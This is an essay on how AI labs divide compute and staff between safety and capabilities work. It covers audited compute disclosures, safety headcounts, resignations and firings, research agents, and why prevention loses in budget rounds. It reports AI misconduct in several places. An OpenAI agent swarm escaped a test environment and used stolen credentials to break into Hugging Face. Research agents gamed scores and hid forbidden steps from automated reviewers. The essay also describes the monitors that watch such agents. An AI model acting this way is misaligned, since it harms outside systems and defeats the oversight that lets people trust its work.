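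Whether it is better to take compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends on assumptions. In Gan's baseline case, taking compute from customers and giving safety more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research gives a result within one percentage point of that. The 75% is an input to the model, not a forecast. Gan also finds that which source requires less sacrifice depends on how much customers stand to gain once the lab has finished developing its most advanced models. To judge this for a real lab, an outsider would need a full breakdown of its compute, including the share used to serve customers.

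### Verified disclosures

Dean and Larsen's system, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, begins with a log of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each job is one of four types: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, or monitoring. An entry for a research job shows who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code and data it ran on. Because AI agents start many jobs, the entry also identifies the agent that launched the job and any further jobs or agents the job started. Without those links, a reviewer could miss that thousands of entries belonged to one experiment.

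For customer work, the log would record the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and whether the exchange feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data, in which case reviewers would have to judge the job without reading it.

The company then converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses. The conversion matters for any team on old hardware, as Superalignment reportedly was. The company also estimates how much capacity is idle because machines are spare, broken or newly installed. In the example disclosure, idle chips make up 7% of the total, nearly twice the share used for non-capabilities research.

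AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Anthropic has done something similar to measure how much research AI performs. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude-based grader rated how automated the work was. Sorting a complete compute log would take more work, and an auditor would have to check the classifier as well as the company.

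Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a workable definition of capabilities work. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, and should still do so after companies have adjusted or redescribed their projects to get around it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree about where a given project belongs. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would pass all three tests, they point out. They reject that definition partly because it would leave companies no exempt compute for improving safety, but they are prepared to drop the exemption for narrow safety work if reviewers find it too hard to apply. Under a cap on capabilities compute, safety researchers would then compete with capability researchers for the same limited allowance, much as they do now.

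The company then publishes its totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen would have it explain its methods and conversion rates, estimate its own error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities belongs under capabilities, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth is misclassified, the chance is about 55%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description, which would be difficult.

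Dean and Larsen want false reports to have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They admit that executives could still lie, and that staff could deceive their own executives. Even so, a chief executive and board who might be liable for the number would probably want someone inside the company to check it first. That internal check could help a safety team more than the publicity would. Superalignment's members never learned what their 20% was a share of, and a company that had to sign off on a figure every fortnight would have to decide what total the share was measured against.

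The last step is an outside audit. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor should check that the compute they can see goes where the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Ideally, he says, the auditors would have government support. The second check could be difficult at companies that get chips from many places. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its capacity and is building dedicated infrastructure of its own, so an auditor would probably need the suppliers' records too.

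Lifland would like the disclosures to be public but considers this less essential than verification. Publication matters much more to a safety team trying to keep its chips, because a confidential audit might satisfy a regulator without researchers, job applicants or journalists learning whether safety's share had fallen.

The main weakness is that a company under pressure to show more safety research, or less capabilities research, can relabel a project without changing the work. In the example lab, capabilities research is sixteen times the size of non-capabilities research, so relabelling one-sixteenth of it would double the reported non-capabilities budget, from 4% to 8% of all compute. As Dean and Larsen observe, companies can drift into this without explicit deception, and the fuzzy boundary makes it easy for a manager to believe the more convenient description. Anthropic had little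 reason to relabel projects in 2026, because reporting 6% rather than 9% had no consequences. A law or an agreement between labs that set a cap or a floor on these shares would give companies a much stronger reason to do it.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand companies having strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could limit error to about 6% even then. That figure is a projection for a proposed system. In the version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

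An error of 6% might be tolerable for their own purpose. In their second example, a lab has cut its total capabilities compute from 66% to 20%, and an auditor who was off by a few points would still see a large cut. Safety research uses a much smaller share of compute. If the 6% is measured against total compute, the error is larger than the imaginary lab's entire non-capabilities budget. If it is measured against the lab's capabilities research, the error is 3.8 points, nearly as large as that budget. An auditor could confirm that a lab had slowed down and still be unable to tell whether its safety researchers had gained or lost half their chips.

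## How safety teams gain and lose people

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked the companies in a survey how many full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers were on their technical safety teams. It told them to count each person once, under their main team. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+".

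### The headcounts that exist

In response to a survey, OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic mentioned alignment science, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), a red team that attacks its own models, safeguards "and more". Meta named its teams, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

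A list of teams gives little information about staffing. In 2026, OpenAI listed the same seven groups it had listed for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and added Preparedness, its programme for catastrophic risks. Any of those seven groups could have doubled or halved in size between the two lists.

Z.ai's reported safety headcount halved in about six months, but it may have lost nobody, because its two answers counted different teams. In the 2025 survey, it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, though post-training staff presumably spend much of their time making models more useful. The later answer covered only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety.

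The best public count for OpenAI is two years old and comes from a former employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on governance until April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left by August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current models, and Kokotajlo's numbers exclude them. He had also left four months before he gave the second figure, although he still had friends at the company.

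| Who | When | Safety staff | What the count covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | About 30 | Long-term AGI safety only | Former employee's estimate |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Long-term AGI safety only | Former employee's estimate |
| Z.ai | December 2025 | 20 to 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | Company's survey answer |
| Z.ai | July 2026 | 10 or more | Product safety centre | Company's survey answer |
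| Whole field | 2025 | About 620 | Technical safety staff at labs and other organisations | Outside estimate |

The last row comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which adds up estimates for each organisation. OpenAI had about 500 research staff in late 2025, so on this count the entire technical safety field was only slightly larger than one lab's research department.

These figures don't reliably show what share of all staff work on safety. Dividing Kokotajlo's 16 by those 500 researchers gives about 3%, but the two numbers are more than a year apart, and the 16 excludes everyone who worked on filters, misuse and testing. The share of OpenAI's researchers who do safety work is probably a good deal higher.

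xAI is the worst case in the index. Its reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and recommended that the company build one. That is a judgement from public material, not a count, and xAI may employ safety staff who publish nothing. Still, the company took part in the 2025 survey, apparently without describing a safety team, and then skipped the 2026 survey. A company with forty safety researchers would have had an easy way to improve its grade.

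### How the numbers change

A safety team grows when executives approve a post and somebody qualified takes it, but few people are qualified. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 experienced safety researchers as a comparison group, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years.

A safety team can shrink without anyone leaving the company. When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, some of its members moved to other teams where, according to Kokotajlo, they could work on similar projects. The company still employed these researchers, but they no longer shared a manager whose job was to request headcount and compute for them, and each now worked for someone with other goals. Merging departments, as OpenAI did with safety and research in July 2026, can have the same effect, but it can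 also help if it gives safety researchers a manager with more power than their old one.

People also move to organizations outside any lab's headcount. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. In its survey answer, OpenAI counts the foundation's grants for testing and safety research as part of its own plan for keeping AGI safe.

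If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, resignations accounted for most of the safety staff OpenAI lost in 2024, with 14 people leaving a group of 30 (47%). He described "people sort of individually giving up" and linked this to OpenAI's turn towards products, though he couldn't speak for everyone who left. Goldman lists eight of those who left, including the cofounder John Schulman and the researcher Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kirchner now works at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the 2026 study with Chen and Wen. Because some people move to rival labs, as Kirchner did, a count of exits from one lab will overstate how many people the field has lost.

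On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked for a combined three years, were "gambling with our lives". His post, quoted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), makes clear that he did pretraining research, the work of building the underlying model, though news reports treated him as a safety whistleblower of sorts. Anthropic therefore lost a capability researcher, and the size of its safety team did not change.

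Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, had left about ten days earlier with much less attention. He was going to METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. On that view, one lab's safety team can't fix its own shortage by arguing better, and someone outside has to change the pressures on all the labs.

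### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had broken company protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three denied this a week later in an open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies.

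The dispute goes back to July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives each side's account of what followed. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

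OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called the matter a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had shared.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policy. The two accounts may be compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing the safety work the company hired him for, especially if nobody had written down what an outside investigator was allowed to see. Bank employees who deal with examiners have rules for this. A lab that invites evaluators in and disciplines staff for what they tell the evaluators needs such rules too, if only so that staff know when they are at risk.

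Losing three people affects OpenAI's capacity less than what the remaining staff conclude from the firings. The people who wrote the letter feared that the company's communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They have a grievance, and no survey of the remaining staff is available to test their view. But a safety researcher who is unsure whether a frank email to METR could get her fired has a clear incentive to hold back. She will probably send a less useful email, a change that her team's headcount will not show.

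### Leverage, and what happens when people use it

A researcher with scarce skills can ask for more chips, more colleagues or a better manager, and threaten to leave if refused. The threat works best when a rival would hire her and her employer wants to keep her. Anna Goldie got an offer of more compute from DeepMind this way. Safety researchers can certainly find other jobs, since several very rich companies recruit from a field of a few hundred people. Whether their employers want to keep them depends on whether executives want what the team produces. Executives who see a safety team mainly as a source of delay would welcome its members' resignations.

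Resignations also change the mix of views on a team. Suppose eight members of a twenty-person team would argue for postponing a risky launch. Five of them resign in protest, and the lab replaces them with people who have read about the resignations and want the job anyway. The team has twenty members again, but perhaps only three or four would argue for a delay. Kokotajlo warned of something like this in 2024. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it was no surprise when each company concluded that it ought to win the race.

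Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should quit. His open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes in the opening that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he calls this motivated reasoning. This is uncomfortable for anyone who works on safety at a lab, because believing that they do more good inside also lets them keep the salary, the colleagues and the interesting problems.

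Some people inside the labs clearly do useful work, though. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while staff with the necessary expertise hardened the research environments and extended the monitoring. METR's investigators also needed people at OpenAI who would talk to them, so an outside evaluator becomes less effective if everyone sympathetic to its work has left. Goldman points out that methods that began as research on controlling future AGI are now among the most effective ways to stop today's models from helping to write malware or make bioweapons. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, felt that he had probably made a positive difference there, though he regretted not leaving sooner.

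Staying makes the most sense for someone with authority that a replacement would use worse, such as control over outside testers' access or a say in whether a model is ready. It makes much less sense for a researcher whose name helps the lab recruit but whose requests for chips the lab keeps refusing. Bengio's advice would also have much more effect if hundreds of people left together than if one person left alone, because a lab can replace five safety researchers far more easily than a whole department.

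Safety staff can use their leverage without resigning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon quit, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Earlier resignations had seldom drawn such support from current employees. The staff who endorsed the warning kept their jobs, their access and their right to ask for resources, and still got the concern into the newspapers. Whether a lab tolerates this is a fair test of how much its safety staff can say, and executives lose nothing by permitting it until the criticism starts to affect customers or regulators.

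### When compute becomes labour

Until recently, a safety researcher could do a full day's work without chips, because reading, writing code and designing tests took mostly human time. That changed with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. Every step uses inference compute, and a researcher with enough chips can keep several agents working at once.

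OpenAI's researchers took up agents very quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in the previous November. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day. This rapid fourfold rise fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

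These are list prices, and OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models. But when a company is short of chips, the list price is a reasonable guide to the revenue it gives up, since it might have sold the same capacity to a customer. At $2,400 a day per person, agents for a twenty-person safety team would cost $48,000 a day, or about $12 million over 250 working days. Anthropic paid the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study $150 an hour, which for twenty people working eight hours is $24,000, half what the agents would cost.

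OpenAI's September post counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure engineers, so its median doesn't show what a typical safety researcher gets.

Agents do some research work well and some badly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found agents could finish, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed three-quarters of the time at complex coding for the systems that serve models. According to the September post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

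Agents can now do alignment research, at least where someone has already worked out how to measure success. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten known model failings, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each failing in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose the next idea. An evaluator kept one test hidden from the agents to check that a method had changed the model's behaviour and not just its scores on the visible tests. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

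The best methods reduced all ten failings and still worked on larger models. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

That comparison favors the agents, as the study acknowledges. The people could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Each agent used about $4 of AI an hour at list prices, so running five for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher would earn in eight hours. The chips for training the small models cost extra, but 150 attempts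 at 30 minutes each would need about 75 chip-hours, a trivial amount for a leading lab.

Experiments on larger models need more compute. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, roughly ten to thirty-five times as large as the ones in the main experiment. A safety team that wants to do the same with its lab's newest model will need the same chips that capability researchers want.

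Monitors also caught agents cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, and some hid a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve their code. Someone therefore has to check the agents' work, which is more difficult on harder problems. No benchmark exists for whether a very capable model is concealing its aims, a question closer to what Superalignment set out to study. An agent that gets the wrong answer to that question could easily persuade a tired human that it is right.

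Labs already use AI for much of the checking. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute that one of its strongest reasoning models reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, which gives an idea of how much labour this saves. At five minutes per transcript, reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours, the weekly work of about 200 full-time staff. No lab would have hired 200 people for that, so in this case automation has mostly not replaced existing staff.

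When automated review replaces existing staff, the lab loses people who can act on what they read. A human reviewer who keeps seeing the same dangerous behaviour can complain to her manager, ask for a bigger team, talk to METR or resign, while an automated monitor sends alerts to whomever the lab has chosen. Cheap agents may also weaken the bargaining position of the remaining researchers, since a lab has less to fear from a resignation when software can do half the job. People who can judge whether an alignment result is sound will probably keep their leverage longest.

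When a safety rule frees up chips, they don't go to safety work by default. On 7 August OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models. OpenAI doesn't report how much of that work was safety research, but says that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise".

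A safety team that lacks compute now also lacks labour, because AI agents need compute to work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A safety team of twenty with an average share would have about 62 agent-days of work each day. An agent-day is worth less than a good researcher's day, but the team would soon plan its projects around the agents' work. If executives then halved its compute, the team would lose 31 agent-days every day, but could still accurately report twenty staff in the next survey.

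## Why prevention loses ordinary budget rounds and gains after accidents

An executive who halves a safety team's compute can give the chips to a product team the same day, and the product team will probably have results from them by the next quarter. The harm, if any, is a somewhat higher chance of an accident that may be years away. Every oversight function has this problem. When a bank's risk managers or a lab's safety testers do their work well, nothing happens, and after a quiet year an executive can't tell whether they prevented an accident or none was coming.

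### What a manager sees when she cuts a control

Suppose a control costs a company $4 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by $10 million a year, so an owner who knew these numbers would keep it.

The manager who decides whether to fund the control doesn't own the company and will be in her post for two years. Each year there is a 2% chance that the control prevents a loss. Over two years, the chance is about 4% (1 minus 0.98 squared).

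| Over two years | Keep the control | Cut the control |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the control | $8 million | $0 |
| Chance of no loss | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Average cost of losses | $10 million | $30 million |
| Spending plus average losses | $18 million | $30 million |

Cutting the control costs the company $12 million on average. But of every 100 managers who cut it, 94 will finish their two years with $8 million saved and no accident. The other six can argue that the accident might have happened anyway, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it would have, because the control reduces the risk without eliminating it. A manager who keeps the control can never show that it prevented an accident.

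Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. A company without the control has a 40% chance of going thirty years without a loss, compared with 74% for a company that has it. Managers at the company without the control could spend their whole careers there believing it was unnecessary.

The example favors prevention by assuming that the risk rises as soon as the manager makes the cut. If the risk takes two years to climb, she has no chance of seeing the harm, and her successor gets the blame. It also assumes that the company pays for all the damage. If an accident does $5 billion of damage and the company pays a tenth of it, the control is worth $100 million a year to everyone affected but still only $10 million to the company.

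The least realistic assumption in this example is that the manager knows the odds. Nobody at an AI lab has figures like these for a model that deceives its developers. An executive who guesses that the risk is 0.3% without the control and 0.1% with it will value the control at $1 million a year and refuse to pay $4 million. If an accident then convinces her that the risk was nearer 3% all along, the same control will look cheap, even though its price and effect haven't changed.

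### Rewards for putting out fires

Good managers make this mistake as well as careless ones, according to *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001). Repenning and Sterman did more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, a factory's output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Capability builds up when people maintain machines, train and look for the causes of defects, and wears away when they stop.

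A manager who is missing her target can improve the process or demand more production. Improvement takes months in a simple machine shop and sometimes years in product development, so under pressure she usually demands production. Her staff then make up some of the extra hours by skipping maintenance. Output rises at once while capability falls slowly, so for a "grace period" the shortcut seems harmless. When output eventually drops, she is behind target again and demands still more production, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

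Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from pressuring staff to produce more. In one illustration, a manager needs six more hours of productive work from each person every week. Her staff free two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement work. She sees six extra hours and concludes that they had been slacking, so she overestimates the effect of her pressure by a factor of three. The staff don't correct her, because they would have to admit what they skipped. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club".

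Over time the trap affects who gets promoted. People notice when someone rescues a late project or restarts a broken line, but not when someone's maintenance keeps a line from breaking. Repenning and Sterman took their title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. A project leader told them that his company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that he had got his own job that way. Senior managers who rose this way will tend to favour people like themselves in the next budget round.

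Most of this research concerns productivity, and oversight functions are probably worse off. A production line without maintenance starts making faulty parts, which somebody will eventually notice, but a neglected safety control may show no sign of trouble until an accident, so the neglect can go unnoticed for years.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why stronger incentives can make the neglect worse. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between a task that her employer can measure and one that he can't. Her pay is *w* + *ax*, where *w* is a fixed salary, *x* is her measured output and *a* is the bonus for each unit of it. An hour on the unmeasured task costs her the bonus she could have earned on the measured one, so raising *a* increases measured output partly by drawing hours away from the unmeasured task.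 If the employer needs both tasks done, and she would do a reasonable amount of each on a flat salary, the best bonus can be zero.

The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable task to one person and the unmeasurable one to another. This is a good argument for a separate oversight function, but it helps less with the budget, because an executive above both people still has to divide the money between them. If her pay and reputation depend on revenue or model performance, she faces the same choice in dividing money between departments that the worker faced in dividing hours between tasks.

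### TD Bank's flat cost paradigm

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. American law requires banks to look for money laundering. Large banks do this with software that checks transactions against rules, known as scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction matches one. Analysts review the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the Treasury. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes how a budget rule weakened this work for most of a decade.

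Senior executives at the bank expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, a rule known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer emailed the executive responsible for the budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed essentially flat. He and the head of the American programme could measure whether they had kept to the budget but not how much laundering they had missed, and in their self-assessments both praised their own ability to work within the paradigm "without compromising risk appetite".

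From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's software did not check 92% of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion. It left out all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payroll and bill payments) and most cheques. The bank had decided on these exclusions between 2008 and 2011 and did not review them systematically afterwards, although staff proposed fixes in 2012, 2019 and 2020. Between 2014 and late 2022, it added no scenarios to the software and removed at least nine.

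Meanwhile, in 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and its personal customers later moved more than $75 billion through it. The software did not monitor Zelle until March 2020. That August, the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in thirty days, so the scenarios covered activity that prosecutors said "effectively could not occur".

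Managers usually postponed improvements rather than refusing them. In 2015 a federal bank regulator told TD to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. Executives paused the project in 2016 for lack of resources, revived it briefly, and stopped it again in 2017, partly because of cost. The bank told the regulator in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never used them. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers listed other monitoring projects as an "opportunity to push out to future years", and the bank didn't finish those either.

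Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze, who led the largest, gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards and deposited cash in accounts under other people's names. On one day in July 2020, he made cash transactions of $372,000 at a Manhattan branch and $290,000 at a different branch. One branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

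More money would not have fixed everything. Sze bribed employees, and the head of the American programme didn't carefully read reports that singled out his network's activity. She thought colleagues were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Still, staff told prosecutors that the budget limits had caused systemic gaps in monitoring, and the bank admitted that it had failed to fund the programme appropriately.

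TD Bank's penalties came to about $3.1 billion, including $1.8 billion to settle with the Justice Department, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Most of the rest was a $1.3 billion penalty from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Fortune (2024) reports that this was the largest penalty FinCEN or the Treasury had ever imposed on a bank that takes deposits. Regulators also limited the bank's growth in the United States, and the investigations had already led its parent company to abandon a $13.4 billion takeover of another American bank. The flat budget became part of the criminal case, and Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)* lists it among the facts that made the offence pervasive.

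Regulators had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme, and FinCEN's director complained of "a poorly resourced and trained staff". TD still held costs flat in later years, so the fine was evidently too small, or too easy to forget, to change how executives set budgets. Public bodies also underfund prevention, as NASA did when it cut its safety staff before the shuttle accidents.

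The TD case only partly fits the example of a manager who stays two years. The bank's chief anti-money-laundering officer joined in 2013, was promoted in about 2017 and again in 2019, and held the top post until 2023, so he was there for nearly the whole period the case covers. But he and the head of the American programme had both left their posts by the time the bank pleaded guilty, which shows that even a manager who stays ten years can leave before the bank is punished.

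The bank's underspending may also have made financial sense given what its executives knew. The court papers don't give the cost of a proper programme, but suppose it needed another $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. Leaving aside the abandoned takeover, underspending would then save money on average unless the chance of a $3.1 billion penalty was about a third or more. Few of the executives would have put it that high before 2024, when their main experience was a $37.5 million fine.

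### When compliance spending is waste

A manager may be right to cut an oversight function. Its staff can spend their days on forms that nobody reads, and the people who run it have their own reasons to ask for more staff. One of the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied created a group of "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow a new development process. At another company, engineers said that a new process had added to their workload, in some cases doubling it, and they worked around the process to meet their deadlines. Adding checkers there would mostly have led engineers to hide their shortcuts better.

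TD Bank's monitoring was also wasteful. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on high-risk customers. Another had found in 2018 that the bank took twice as long as the industry average to test its scenarios. If TD had hired more analysts without fixing the settings, many of them would have spent their time on false alarms. Much of the $18.3 trillion was also ordinary, low-risk money, and a bank would waste money by examining every payroll transfer as closely as a large cash deposit.

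But waste is a reason to find out what each control catches. Banks do this through threshold testing. If a scenario raises an alert at $10,000, analysts look at a sample of transactions just below that amount. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high, and if hardly any are, the bank might be able to raise it. From 2018 to 2022, TD did this for only one of its roughly forty American scenarios, because of competing priorities and limited resources. The flat budget therefore left executives without evidence of where they could safely cut spending.

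They went on saving without it. For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would reduce false alarms or leave the number of alerts the same. A budget sheet doesn't show whether alerts fell because the software became more accurate or because it stopped checking transactions. An AI lab that makes its monitoring cheaper will face the same ambiguity, though it can plant examples of known bad behaviour in its systems and count how many the cheaper monitor misses.

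### Drug plants between inspections

TD's history is one case, which prosecutors wrote up because it ended badly. Drug factories provide evidence that standards slip in ordinary companies too. Written procedures there control how staff make, test and record each batch. In *Decay, shock, and renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records to measure how well plants around the world followed those procedures. They found that adherence tended to decay over time, that the decay was widespread, and that an FDA inspection halted it.

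This happened in an industry with strict rules and products that can kill people. The Illinois News Bureau quotes Anand, who teaches at the University of Illinois, saying that when people stop following the steps, "the consistency of products erodes over time". The Carlson School of Management, where Siemsen worked, says inspections renew a plant's attention to compliance. So a plant can recover without an accident if it is inspected by someone with the power to penalize it.

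The study measures how well plants followed routines, not how much they spent on quality, so it doesn't show how budgets changed. Compliance can decay because of boredom, staff turnover or habit as well as cuts. The study does suggest that money alone won't keep an oversight function effective, because a plant can keep its quality staff and still follow its routines less closely over time. The amount of decay also varied a good deal between plants, so managers presumably have some control over it.

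### OpenAI's summer of 2026

AI labs had their own shock in July 2026 with the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's models also got into four other services, which the company has not named. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but it may have had "Critical" hacking abilities, and OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to pause development at that level until it had worked out further protections.

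Safety work then got concessions it had rarely won in ordinary budget rounds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that, besides the two-week training pause, the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Right after the break-in, the company had stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it let each type of work resume only after checking it. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and safety and alignment jobs had priority.

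OpenAI says all this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Forlini. Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of building the new controls and holding back a large training run, for which OpenAI gave no figure.

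The accident was only one reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to The Deep View's summary, Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI's strongest models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. More than 1,100 employees of the leading labs had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. Executives naturally prefer to say they were already planning to act, but OpenAI admitted that it had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and it widened that monitoring within weeks of the break-in.

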